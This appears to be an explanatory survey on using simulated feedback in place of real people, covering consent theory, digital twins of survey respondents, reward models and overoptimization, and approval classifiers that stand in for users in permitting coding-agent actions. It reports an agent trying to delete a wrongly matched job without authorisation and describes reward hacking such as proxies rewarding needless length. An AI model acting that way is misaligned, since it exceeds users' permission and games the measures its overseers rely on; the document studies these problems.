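# Simulated and real human feedback as evidence of preferences and consent

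## Preferences, feedback and consent, and the models that simulate them

Someone has booked a hotel room through an AI assistant, and a meeting now clashes with the trip. The assistant could ask whether to cancel the room, or it could predict from her calendar and how she handled earlier clashes that she would say yes, and cancel without asking. Developers now use such predictions in many settings where they used to ask people. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, answer surveys in place of respondents, play customers in companies' chatbot tests, and rate answers in place of paid raters. They also stand in for users in approving the actions of AI agents, which are systems that can run commands or send messages as well as write text.

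The loss from a substitution like this depends on what the guest's "yes" was for, and it could have served three purposes. The assistant, and anyone else who heard it, would have learned what she wants. The developer could have recorded it as a training signal and adjusted the assistant to handle similar clashes in the same way. It would also have given the assistant permission to cancel the booking. Because the booking is hers, the assistant may not cancel it until she agrees.

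If the prediction is right and she would have said yes, the assistant has learned about as much about her wishes as it would have by asking her, and a developer might train on the predicted answer. But she hasn't permitted anything, and she may not know that the room is gone. If she complains and the company replies that its model was right about her, the reply is true but doesn't address her complaint.

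### Preference, feedback, consent and refusal

A *preference* is what a person wants or would choose, whether or not they have said so. *Feedback* is a person's expressed reaction to an output or action, such as a rating, a correction or a complaint. Feedback is evidence of preference, though often weaker than it looks. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training from human judgments, points out that the answer a rater picks is only the best of those shown, and all of them may be wrong. Companies also log behavior, such as how long someone stays on a page or whether they repeat a question. This behavior may reveal a preference too, but it is not feedback in this sense because the person did not mean it as a reaction to anything.

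*Consent* is a person's actual act of permitting something that would otherwise wrong them or exceed another's authority. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of borrowing a car to reach the airport. The owner has a right that others not take the car, and everyone else has a matching duty. By agreeing to lend it, the owner waives the right for that occasion, so the borrower no longer has the duty. Taking the car may still be bad, perhaps because the owner's family needs it more, but it no longer wrongs the owner. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, likewise writes that permissive consent "releases people from duties".

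*Refusal* is a person's actual act of withholding or withdrawing permission. In medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the consent requirement gives the patient, a single non-expert, "veto power" over some interventions. Someone who has said nothing has neither consented nor refused. The philosophy paper *Permissive consent* describes consent as working against background rules of the form "S may not do X, unless R consents", so the prohibition still applies when the hotel guest is silent.

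The same paper stresses that the power to consent is discretionary. A person may use it on a whim or against their own best interests, so even an excellent argument that the guest should want her room cancelled doesn't settle whether the assistant may cancel it. Her consent also has a limited scope, so agreeing to lose the room doesn't mean she has agreed to lose the flight. The outward act alone isn't enough, since someone who nods because of a death threat hasn't given permission. Philosophers ask more generally how informed, free and competent a person must be for their consent to count.

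Theorists disagree about whether a person can consent purely in their own mind, which matters for predicting consent. On the mental-state view, a person consents by mentally waiving a right, and telling others only informs them of a change that has already happened. On the behavioural view, communicating, or at least trying to, is part of the act that changes what others may do. If the mental-state view is correct, it might seem that a good enough model of someone's mind could detect their consent without anyone asking them.

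*Permissive consent* argues against the view that consent is a mental state. It describes a woman who privately doesn't mind if a suitor kisses her hand, but tells him he may not because a richer suitor is watching. He kisses her hand anyway. He is right that she doesn't mind, but he still wrongs her because she refused and had the right to refuse. Defenders of the mental-state view would have to say that he did nothing she hadn't allowed, although they can still blame him for acting on such poor evidence.

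On either view, the guest in the hotel case has not consented. Both views require something she has done, and the assistant has only predicted what she would do if asked. She has never considered cancelling, so there is no waiver in her mind for a model to detect. Renzo's position is probably the easiest for a predicting assistant to satisfy, since it doesn't require communication, but full consent still requires that the person has formed the relevant mental state and that the other party is sensitive to it. The claim that someone would have consented if asked, under stated conditions, is a claim of hypothetical consent, and its moral weight is a separate question.

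An assistant doesn't have to ask every time. The guest could have told it months ago to cancel any booking that clashes with work, and giving that instruction is also an actual act of consent. How much such a rule permits depends on how much the user decided when writing it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) therefore treats permission as partly a matter of commitment, since a rule that tells the agent to ask leaves the decision for later, however carefully the user wrote it. Consent to one thing also doesn't extend to related things. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) separates consenting to have an AI agent added to one's computer from consenting to have it running in the background, and holds that a software update that quietly switches on AI features doesn't meet the standard for consent to adding an agent.

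Agents don't fit well with the older picture of consent, in which a person agrees to an action and someone performs it, because one request may set off further actions involving other services and agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that if the user changes their mind halfway, an agent further down the chain may carry on as though they still consented. An agent's actions can also affect people who never dealt with it. If the hotel guest was sharing the room with a friend, her "yes" would not obviously have covered the friend.

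### Training on human judgments

Several kinds of stand-in exist mainly to supply a training signal. After its first training, a language model only continues text, so it may follow a question with fragments of web pages. Lambert describes the standard method for turning it into an assistant, which OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers. Next, they show people two or more answers to the same prompt, record which they prefer, and use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer to a prompt a single numerical score. Then they use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

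The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one scores 2 points higher, its chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every score would change none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers and doesn't measure how satisfied anybody is.

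*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by having it produce outputs and adjusting it towards those that score higher. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random and gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Over many rounds, training makes the choices that earned points more likely, until the thermostat turns the heater on only when the room is cold. For a chat assistant, each output is a whole answer, and the reward model scores it. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the assistant drifts far from its original behaviour, because training too hard against an imperfect score can make the answers worse, a problem called overoptimization.

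In this recipe, people compare answers only to train the reward model. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. In the last step, reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, so no rater had to read them.

### The kinds of stand-in

The reward model, built from raters' comparisons, is thus one stand-in for their further judgments. An *LLM judge* does a similar job with less preparation, since the developer collects no new human judgments for it. It is a general large language model (LLM) that the developer prompts with instructions for rating an output or conversation, perhaps with a list of things to look for. It can replace a paid rater in training, or the people who would otherwise compare finished systems.

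Developers can also replace the person in a conversation with a *user simulator*, a language model that writes the user's messages to an AI system. To make a *role-playing simulator*, a developer instructs a general assistant model to act as a user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, give theirs a goal, such as getting a text rewritten concisely, and tell it to avoid being too detailed. In more elaborate versions, they start with a real user's first message or add a persona, such as an impatient user. The basic version requires no data from users and represents a generic user. However, developers have trained the underlying model to write complete, orderly answers, and most people don't write requests that way.

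A *fine-tuned simulator* is a model trained further on messages that real users wrote. For *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) started from WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and users in 192 countries, and kept about 384,000 of them after removing near-duplicates. Assistant training teaches a model to reply to users. Naous and colleagues reversed the roles, training their model to produce the user's next message from the conversation so far and a one-line summary of the user's goal. The model also learned when to stop, since real users tend to leave without a closing message. Another model wrote the summaries, so the descriptions of users' goals did not come from the users themselves.

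Such a simulator substitutes for the reactions of people like those in its data, at the time they wrote. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned one on WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, with assistants that are now several generations old. It doesn't reflect anything people have learned since then about talking to AI systems.

A *digital twin* is a model that receives detailed data about one person, such as their past survey answers or emails, and predicts what that person would answer. In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) distinguish two uses of such a model with invented cases. Diego's clinic builds a twin from his therapy transcripts, prescriptions and sleep data, and tests changes to his treatment on the twin before trying them on him. Maya's twin answers her email and attends minor meetings in her name, and it commits her to deadlines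 she would have questioned.

Diego's twin informs his therapist. It can do that badly, for instance by predicting that involving his family would help when he says it would harm him, but the therapist can still ask Diego. Maya's twin makes decisions that bind her, so accuracy, which matters in both cases, would not be enough in hers. For that use, Bonagiri and colleagues want the twin's authority to be revocable and limited to a purpose, so that a twin that drafts emails needs separate authorisation before it accepts a contract.

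An *approval classifier* is a model that decides whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead without the user's approval. The clearest examples come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its classifier as "a substitute for a human approver". The classifier is a language model that follows written rules. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could influence its decision. It is instructed to check whether the user authorised the action, which is stricter than checking whether the action fits the user's goal. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared cluster of computers, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this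 because the user may have meant a different job, and this one may belong to someone else.

OpenAI's version for its Codex agent hands the request to a separate agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this reviewer weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI's documentation calls the arrangement "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it doesn't widen what the agent can reach without review. That describes the settings accurately, but when the reviewer approves an action, it runs without the user's approval.

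Both of these systems look for permission at least partly in what the user has already said. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) relies more openly on prediction. It proposes to ask people what data they would share in a range of described scenarios, learn to predict such decisions, and then make them on users' behalf. This approach is much closer to that of the assistant that cancels the hotel room.

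### Why developers use them

One obvious reason to simulate human feedback is that it costs less. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgment at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, against less than a cent for a judgment from a strong AI model. A model also answers immediately and as often as needed, which matters when training requires huge numbers of conversations. The two sources also differ in their errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but not very biased, while AI-generated preference data has little noise and a lot of bias. Averaging over more answers reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias that all the answers share.

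Suh and colleagues mention that, apart from any savings, using simulated users spares real ones from talking to a model that is still being trained. Diego's clinic could give a similar reason for trying a painful message on the twin first.

Users have limited attention for approval requests. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant requests make long unattended tasks impossible and make users less safe, because people respond by switching the checks off, writing rules that allow nearly everything, or approving commands they haven't understood. Anthropic gives much the same reason. The practice is no longer niche. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) set 14 August as the start date for most subscribers, and an October update extended the default to most Claude apps.

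## Digital twins of individual survey respondents

A digital twin's survey answers are meant to show what one particular person thinks. Researchers can check them by asking that person the same questions. The results of these tests vary widely, mostly because "accurate" can mean either that the twin's answers are close to the person's or that they distinguish that person from everyone else.

### Agents built from interviews

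For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, race, education and politics. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, starting with their life story. The researchers made an agent for each person by putting the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and telling the model to imitate that person. The people and their agents then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes and behaviour. They also took a personality test and played five economic games, with real money at stake for the people.

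The paper's best-known figure, 85%, measures the agents' accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. The agents chose the same answer as their person on 68.85% of the survey questions, so they got nearly a third wrong, on questions where random guessing would get 27% right. When the people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives about 0.85. The division is reasonable, since no model could reliably predict answers that people change within two weeks. But agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology already scored 71% on this relative scale, so the interview added 14 points.

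The interviews did not reduce the average error in the economic games. Simile, a startup based on the work, raised $100 million in February 2026.

### The Columbia study

The interview data is not public, and *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders can't easily tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Peng and Gui's team, mostly at Columbia University, instead used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for which Olivier Toubia and colleagues had asked more than 2,000 Americans over 500 questions. Each person spent almost two and a half hours answering them across four sessions. More than half of the questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, common biases in judgment, and prices.

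To build each twin, Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all of one person's answers. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on topics including hiring by algorithm, sharing misinformation, luxury goods and privacy. The studies had 164 outcomes registered in advance, and 1,784 people took part. Each twin answered the same questions as the person it was based on.

They defined accuracy by how far a twin's answer was from the person's, relative to the length of the scale:

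$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average absolute error}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

Suppose four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, which has a range of 4. They answer 3, 4, 5 and 4, and a model answers 4 for everyone. Its errors are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.5/4, or 87.5%. Yet its answers contain no information about how the four people differ. Another model answers 2, 3, 4 and 3. Each answer is one point too low, so its accuracy is only 75%, although it ranks the people correctly.

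For this reason Peng and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each outcome, comparing twins' answers with real answers across people. The model that is always one point too low would get a perfect correlation of 1. For the model that always answers 4 the correlation is undefined, because its answers never vary, and the study counts such cases as 0. The researchers compared the full twins with the same model given less information, and with random answers:

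| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| All answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |

Most of the 75% accuracy can be achieved without knowing anything about the person. Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The correlation improved, but at 0.197 it is still weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated theirs across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure just by knowing which statements most people agree with.

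The twins' average answer estimated the average human answer about as well as asking ten people would. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data plus some participants' real answers to the new question. It matched the twins' correlation with about 180 participants' answers, but its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650. So the language model was only part of the problem, because the 500 answers contained little information about the new ones.

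Peng and colleagues sorted the twins' errors into five distortions. One is that the twins differ too little from each other. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of the model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Another is stereotyping, since the twins' answers were closer still to those of the model given only demographic facts. A third is that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a survey of twins would misrepresent some groups more than others.

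Peng and colleagues also describe ideological biases in the twins' answers, in favour of both people and technology. The twins' answers showed more trust in others than their human counterparts' did, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. The twins also rated online targeting as less of a privacy intrusion. A company that used twins to find out whether its customers minded being targeted would underestimate their objections.

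The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins answered factual questions correctly where people didn't know the answer, and failed to reproduce some well-known inconsistencies in human choice. One of these is the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed it strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the classic result probably leaked into the twins' answers from the model's training text. Such leakage would also make twins look better in any test that reuses famous experiments.

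### Predicting the question instead of the person

Real twins are similar to the model that answers 4 for everyone. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed four datasets with more than 400,000 participants in total. For each question, they subtracted the average human answer from both the people's answers and the model's predictions, and measured how much of the remaining variation the model explained. In the example above, the average is 4, so the people's deviations are −1, 0, 1 and 0, while the model's are all zero and explain none of the variation.

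In the first version of the paper, from August 2026, the twins explained 3.05% of this variation, compared with a human benchmark of 53.6%. The 3.05% comes from the Columbia data, where Ahn and colleagues could use 1,728 participants, though it is sometimes quoted as if it came from all 400,000 people. Results in the other datasets ranged from below 1% to nearly 11%, with the highest on four political questions, including party identification. A revised version uses the specification that each dataset's creators used for their main results, and the Columbia figure rises to 4.44%.

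The human benchmark estimates how much of the variation in answers is stable, which is the most that any predictor could explain. A person's own earlier answer explains less than this because it is partly noise too. In the revised paper, people's answers to the same Twin-2K-500 questions about four weeks apart had a correlation of 0.612, so the earlier answers explained about 37% of the variation (0.612 squared). The twins explained 5.28% on the same questions. A person's earlier answer was therefore about seven times as informative as a twin built from hundreds of their other answers.

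Ahn and colleagues also compared the twins with a predictor that used no information about the person and gave the average of other participants' answers. This predictor was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, with 76.9% against 75.8% in the Columbia study. The result casts doubt on figures like the 85% from the interview agents. Toubia and colleagues had reported a similar figure for their first twins, whose accuracy was 88% of people's own consistency on a retest. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins scored 89% and the average answer scored 92.6%.

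This comparison slightly disadvantages twins, because an average is available only after real people have answered the question, while a twin can answer a question that nobody has asked yet. A twin's answers also contain some real information about the person it represents. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the Columbia twins to other participants 10,000 times, the mismatched twins never explained more than 0.03% of the variation.

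The twins' main weakness is predicting how a particular person reacts to a particular question. Some people generally give higher answers than others, but this tendency accounted for only about 6% of the variation on the Twin-2K-500 questions. Stable reactions to specific questions accounted for 55%, of which the language model recovered a tenth. Someone can be easygoing about most things and still hate anyone touching their travel bookings. A description of their personality won't reveal this unless it mentions travel or something close to it.

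### Group averages and experimental effects

Language models are much better at predicting groups than individuals, as expected if they have learned the typical answer to each question. In *Predicting results of social science experiments using large language models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) tested predictions for 70 experiments and found a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. Each effect was a difference between the average answers of groups that saw different material, so the model didn't have to predict any individual's answers correctly.

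Fine-tuning can improve group predictions further. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two fairly small open models on SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that these models matched the distribution of people's answers in unseen studies 12 to 13% better than GPT-4o. Ahn and colleagues then tested one of the models on individuals. After ordinary fine-tuning, it explained 7.57% of the individual variation in the studies it had trained on and 0.73% in new ones. Another training method raised the figure for new studies to 1.83%, about the same as a small model with no such training. Training on the public's responses to experiments apparently taught the model very little about which people would respond differently from the rest.

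Groups within a population are harder to simulate than the population as a whole. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and uses no interviews or individual training records. On opinion surveys, it correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model given a few examples, reached 82.9% and was more accurate than the specialised system on new questions.

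Predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size, just as digital twins can rank people correctly even if every prediction is a point too low. In the latest version of their paper, Park and colleagues simulated five experiments with their best-informed agents. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones but were typically about five times too large. A researcher who planned a real study around them would recruit too few people to detect the true effect.

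### User drift

In simulated experiments, the simulated person may also change with the treatment, which comparing averages would not necessarily reveal. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this *user drift* in *The Illusion of Intervention*. Suppose a company wants to know which of two AI health coaches people prefer, so it has a simulated 30-year-old man talk to both. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other keeps things general. Lin, Yun and colleagues argue that the two conversations may no longer be with the same man, because the model may write him as a serious athlete to keep the technical conversation coherent and as someone who rarely exercises in the other.

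In a real experiment, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything that happened before they met the coach. A language model, however, fills in whatever the persona leaves out by inferring it from the whole conversation, including the coach's side. It learned to do this from text about a world in which people choose what they encounter, and where technical coaching goes mostly to athletes. Lin and colleagues therefore compare a simulated experiment to an observational study, in which a researcher only watches who chose what. Write $L$ for the persona's stated traits, $X$ for the unstated ones, $A$ for the coach and $Y$ for the user's rating. The average rating of coach $a$ in the simulation is then

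$$E[Y \mid A=a, L] = \sum_x E[Y \mid A=a, X=x, L] \; P(X=x \mid A=a, L)$$

In a randomised experiment with real people, the last term would be $P(X=x \mid L)$, because the coach can't change who the users already were. In the simulation, this term depends on $a$.

The effect can be large. If athletes rate every coach 3 out of 5 and everyone else rates every coach 4, the choice of coach makes no difference to anybody. But if the technical coach turns 80% of the simulated users into athletes and the general coach turns only 20%, the technical coach will average 3.2 and the general coach 3.8. The company would conclude that people prefer the general coach.

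To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about something the coach could not have changed, such as their race. If the answers differ between the two coaches, the users differ too. Lin and colleagues found such differences in several major families of models. To reduce the resulting bias, they ask the simulated users about further traits after both conversations, pick one of the answers at random, add it to the persona for both coaches and rerun the experiment. This reduced the bias substantially when the added traits were relevant to the coach and the rating. Less relevant traits helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse, so the experimenter needs a fairly good idea of which traits matter before starting.

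Drift also occurs when researchers change the persona itself. In an example from *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), changing only a simulated user's attitude to risk can also change which colour of phone case it picks. Such side effects can distort results even when the simulated user passes the usual check by correctly reporting the attitude it was given. Peng and colleagues may have had a related problem, since their twins did worse on outcomes where different participants saw different versions of a question.

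### Richer data, fine-tuning and newer models

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and personality tests may not be the most useful information about a person. Better models and data might therefore improve digital twins, and several groups tested this in 2026.

The most favourable results come from Kinzinger and Hartmann, who built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey. Each twin used up to 766 of a person's answers to predict 183 others. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590, about three times the Columbia figure. With one model, using the full set of answers instead of no personal information raised accuracy by 10.8 points, compared with 1.4 points in the Columbia study.

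But Kinzinger and Hartmann used a different kind of question. They divided one pool of survey questions at random, so many of the held-out questions were closely related to ones whose answers the twins already had. Most were about circumstances such as work, housing, income and migration, and only about 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. A model given many details about someone's job and household can infer further facts of that sort. This is useful to a market researcher, but it is weak evidence that a twin could predict what the person would want in a new situation.

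Park and colleagues' new version, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, responds more directly to the Columbia study. It uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives some agents both the interview and the person's survey answers. Agents given only demographic facts reproduced the problem found in the Columbia study, agreeing with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with their own person only 61% of the time. Agents given both sources agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with their own person 73% of the time, compared with the 80% of the time that people agreed with themselves. Across eight measures of distortion, the richer data typically closed about half of the gap between the demographic agents and real people.

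Hyper-rationality did not improve, and in the economic games none of the agents predicted people's choices better than the average choice did. One reason the paper gives for the success on the survey is that the interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in another four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for instance, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Ahn and colleagues' twins did far better on policy questions than on the rest, which fits this explanation and suggests that a persona can only help with questions related to what it records.

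Adding detail to a persona can make the simulation less accurate. Bhattacharyya (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that as persona descriptions became more elaborate, the simulated people became more alike, and their answers often matched real ones less well. DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind Twin-2K-500, reports that richer personas can also make simulated opinions more progressive. Park and colleagues found almost no political slant in their best-informed agents, perhaps because the detail came from the people being simulated. A model that invents a persona's life story can add its own biases to it.

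Fine-tuning has mostly helped with questions like those in the training data. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers, and Ahn and colleagues found that the resulting twins had a more realistic spread of answers but explained 2.31% of individual variation, down from 4.44%. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model did better and reduced most distortions further, but it was trained partly on people's responses to the tasks used to test it.

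Newer models have made little difference to how well digital twins predict individuals' answers. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best correlation, 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Park and colleagues' interview-only agents matched 69.4% of survey answers with Claude Opus 5.5, hardly more than the 68.85% they matched in 2024. The large gains in reasoning and coding over those two years don't seem to have improved predictions of individuals. The data may simply lack the necessary information, in which case someone would have to ask respondents for it.

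### The dispute over the word "twin"

In engineering, a digital twin is a model of a physical object, such as a jet engine, kept up to date with measurements from that object. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) object that researchers applied the metaphor to personalised language models without properly analysing whether it fits, and they think the problem goes beyond wording. Peng and colleagues propose "comparative profiles" as a better term, because their twins were more useful for ranking people than for predicting any one person's answer.

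Kinzinger and Hartmann keep the word "twin" but set a lower standard for it. They accept that every twin loses information about the person it represents, and consider it good enough if it behaves as a similar person might have. That standard suits market research, where one customer can often represent others of the same kind. It is too low for predicting which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose, or for deciding whether to cancel the hotel guest's room, since someone very similar to the guest might be glad to have it cancelled even if she would not.

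## Reward models in place of human raters

A reward model has an easier task than a digital twin, since it only predicts which of two answers raters would generally choose. But developers also train assistants to score as highly as possible on these predictions. This training favours answers unlike the ones the raters compared, and the predictions may be wrong for those answers.

### From choices to scores

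Suppose an assistant drafts two replies to the hotel guest, one offering to cancel her room and one asking whether the meeting could move. A rater picks the second, and the developer stores this choice with thousands of others. To build the reward model, the developer takes a language model and replaces the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score $r$.

Training then adjusts the model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the raters' choices. The loss for one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the two scores, gives to the rater's actual choice. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard form, which training averages over all pairs:

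$$-\log P(\text{chosen} > \text{rejected}) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two replies have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen reply is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 when it is 2 points behind. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore change it the most.

Developers use the final scores for reinforcement learning or for *best-of-n sampling*, in which the assistant writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the assistant.

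### Overoptimization

A reward model is a proxy, an imperfect measure of what people want. To find out when overoptimization starts to make the answers worse, researchers would have to pay raters again at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used another model in place of the human raters.

Gao and colleagues took a reward model from InstructGPT with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized an assistant against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer at almost no cost, they could track the gold score as the proxy score rose.

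They measured the amount of optimization by how far the assistant had moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting assistant gives answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimization, and the average is over the optimized assistant's answers. If the optimized assistant gives each of its answers 55 times as often as the starting assistant did, the divergence is $\log 55$, or about 4. Gao and colleagues use $d$, the square root of the divergence. They calculate the divergence for best-of-n sampling as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, though according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) this is only an upper bound.

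The true reward from best-of-n sampling followed a simple curve:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors catch up with it. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, it develops like this:

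| Distance $d$ | Samples $n$ | True reward $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 148 | 1 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

A reward of 0 is the starting assistant's average. Up to about 148 samples, picking the highest-scoring answer gives the user a better answer. With 24 million, the highest-scoring answer would be no better on average than the first one the assistant wrote, although its proxy score would be higher than with fewer samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

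For reinforcement learning, the curve is $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also rises and then falls. Reinforcement learning moves the assistant much further for the same gain, so equal values of $d$ don't mean equal amounts of optimization under the two methods. In these experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting assistant worked no better than stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

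They give two main reasons why the proxy's scores diverge from the true ones. The first is ordinary noise. The highest-scoring of many answers is probably good, but the proxy has probably also overrated it. Under simple assumptions, this slows the improvement but never reverses it. The second is answers unlike anything in the training data, which probably cause the reversal. If longer answers were usually better in the raters' comparisons, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the assistant will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

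Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced the problem, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance. Developers can also ask raters to judge the assistant's current answers during training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final reward. New human judgments are therefore most useful where training has taken the assistant beyond what the earlier raters saw.

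Because a model stood in for the human raters, the experiment leaves out the errors that arise when raters' choices differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The curve seems fairly general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train an assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

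In recent work, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far an assistant can safely move given the number of comparisons $M$. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Allowing much more divergence than $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. The logarithm makes progress slow. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the useful divergence but raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. This makes cheap simulated comparisons attractive, provided that they contain the same information as human ones.

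### AlpacaFarm and deliberate noise

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built simulated raters so that researchers could try out training methods before paying human raters. They made 13 by giving three OpenAI models different prompts and examples. One prompt asked the model to prefer long answers, and another asked it to prefer short ones. In the version for training, they also flipped 25% of the choices at random. A thousand comparisons cost about $6 with simulated raters, compared with $300 with people.

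Before the flips, the pool agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, and another human rater agreed with that majority 66% of the time. Dubois and colleagues then trained assistants with several methods, once on simulated choices and once on human ones, and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.98 across all the systems they evaluated and 0.94 without the existing models they hadn't trained.

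GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people about as often as the pool did, but training without the pool and the random flips gave different results from training on human choices. When Dubois and colleagues used human choices, the assistants improved as the proxy score rose and then got worse, whereas with choices from the single GPT-4 prompt they kept improving. With the single prompt, best-of-n sampling with 1,024 answers also looked much better than reinforcement learning, which strongly contradicted the human results.

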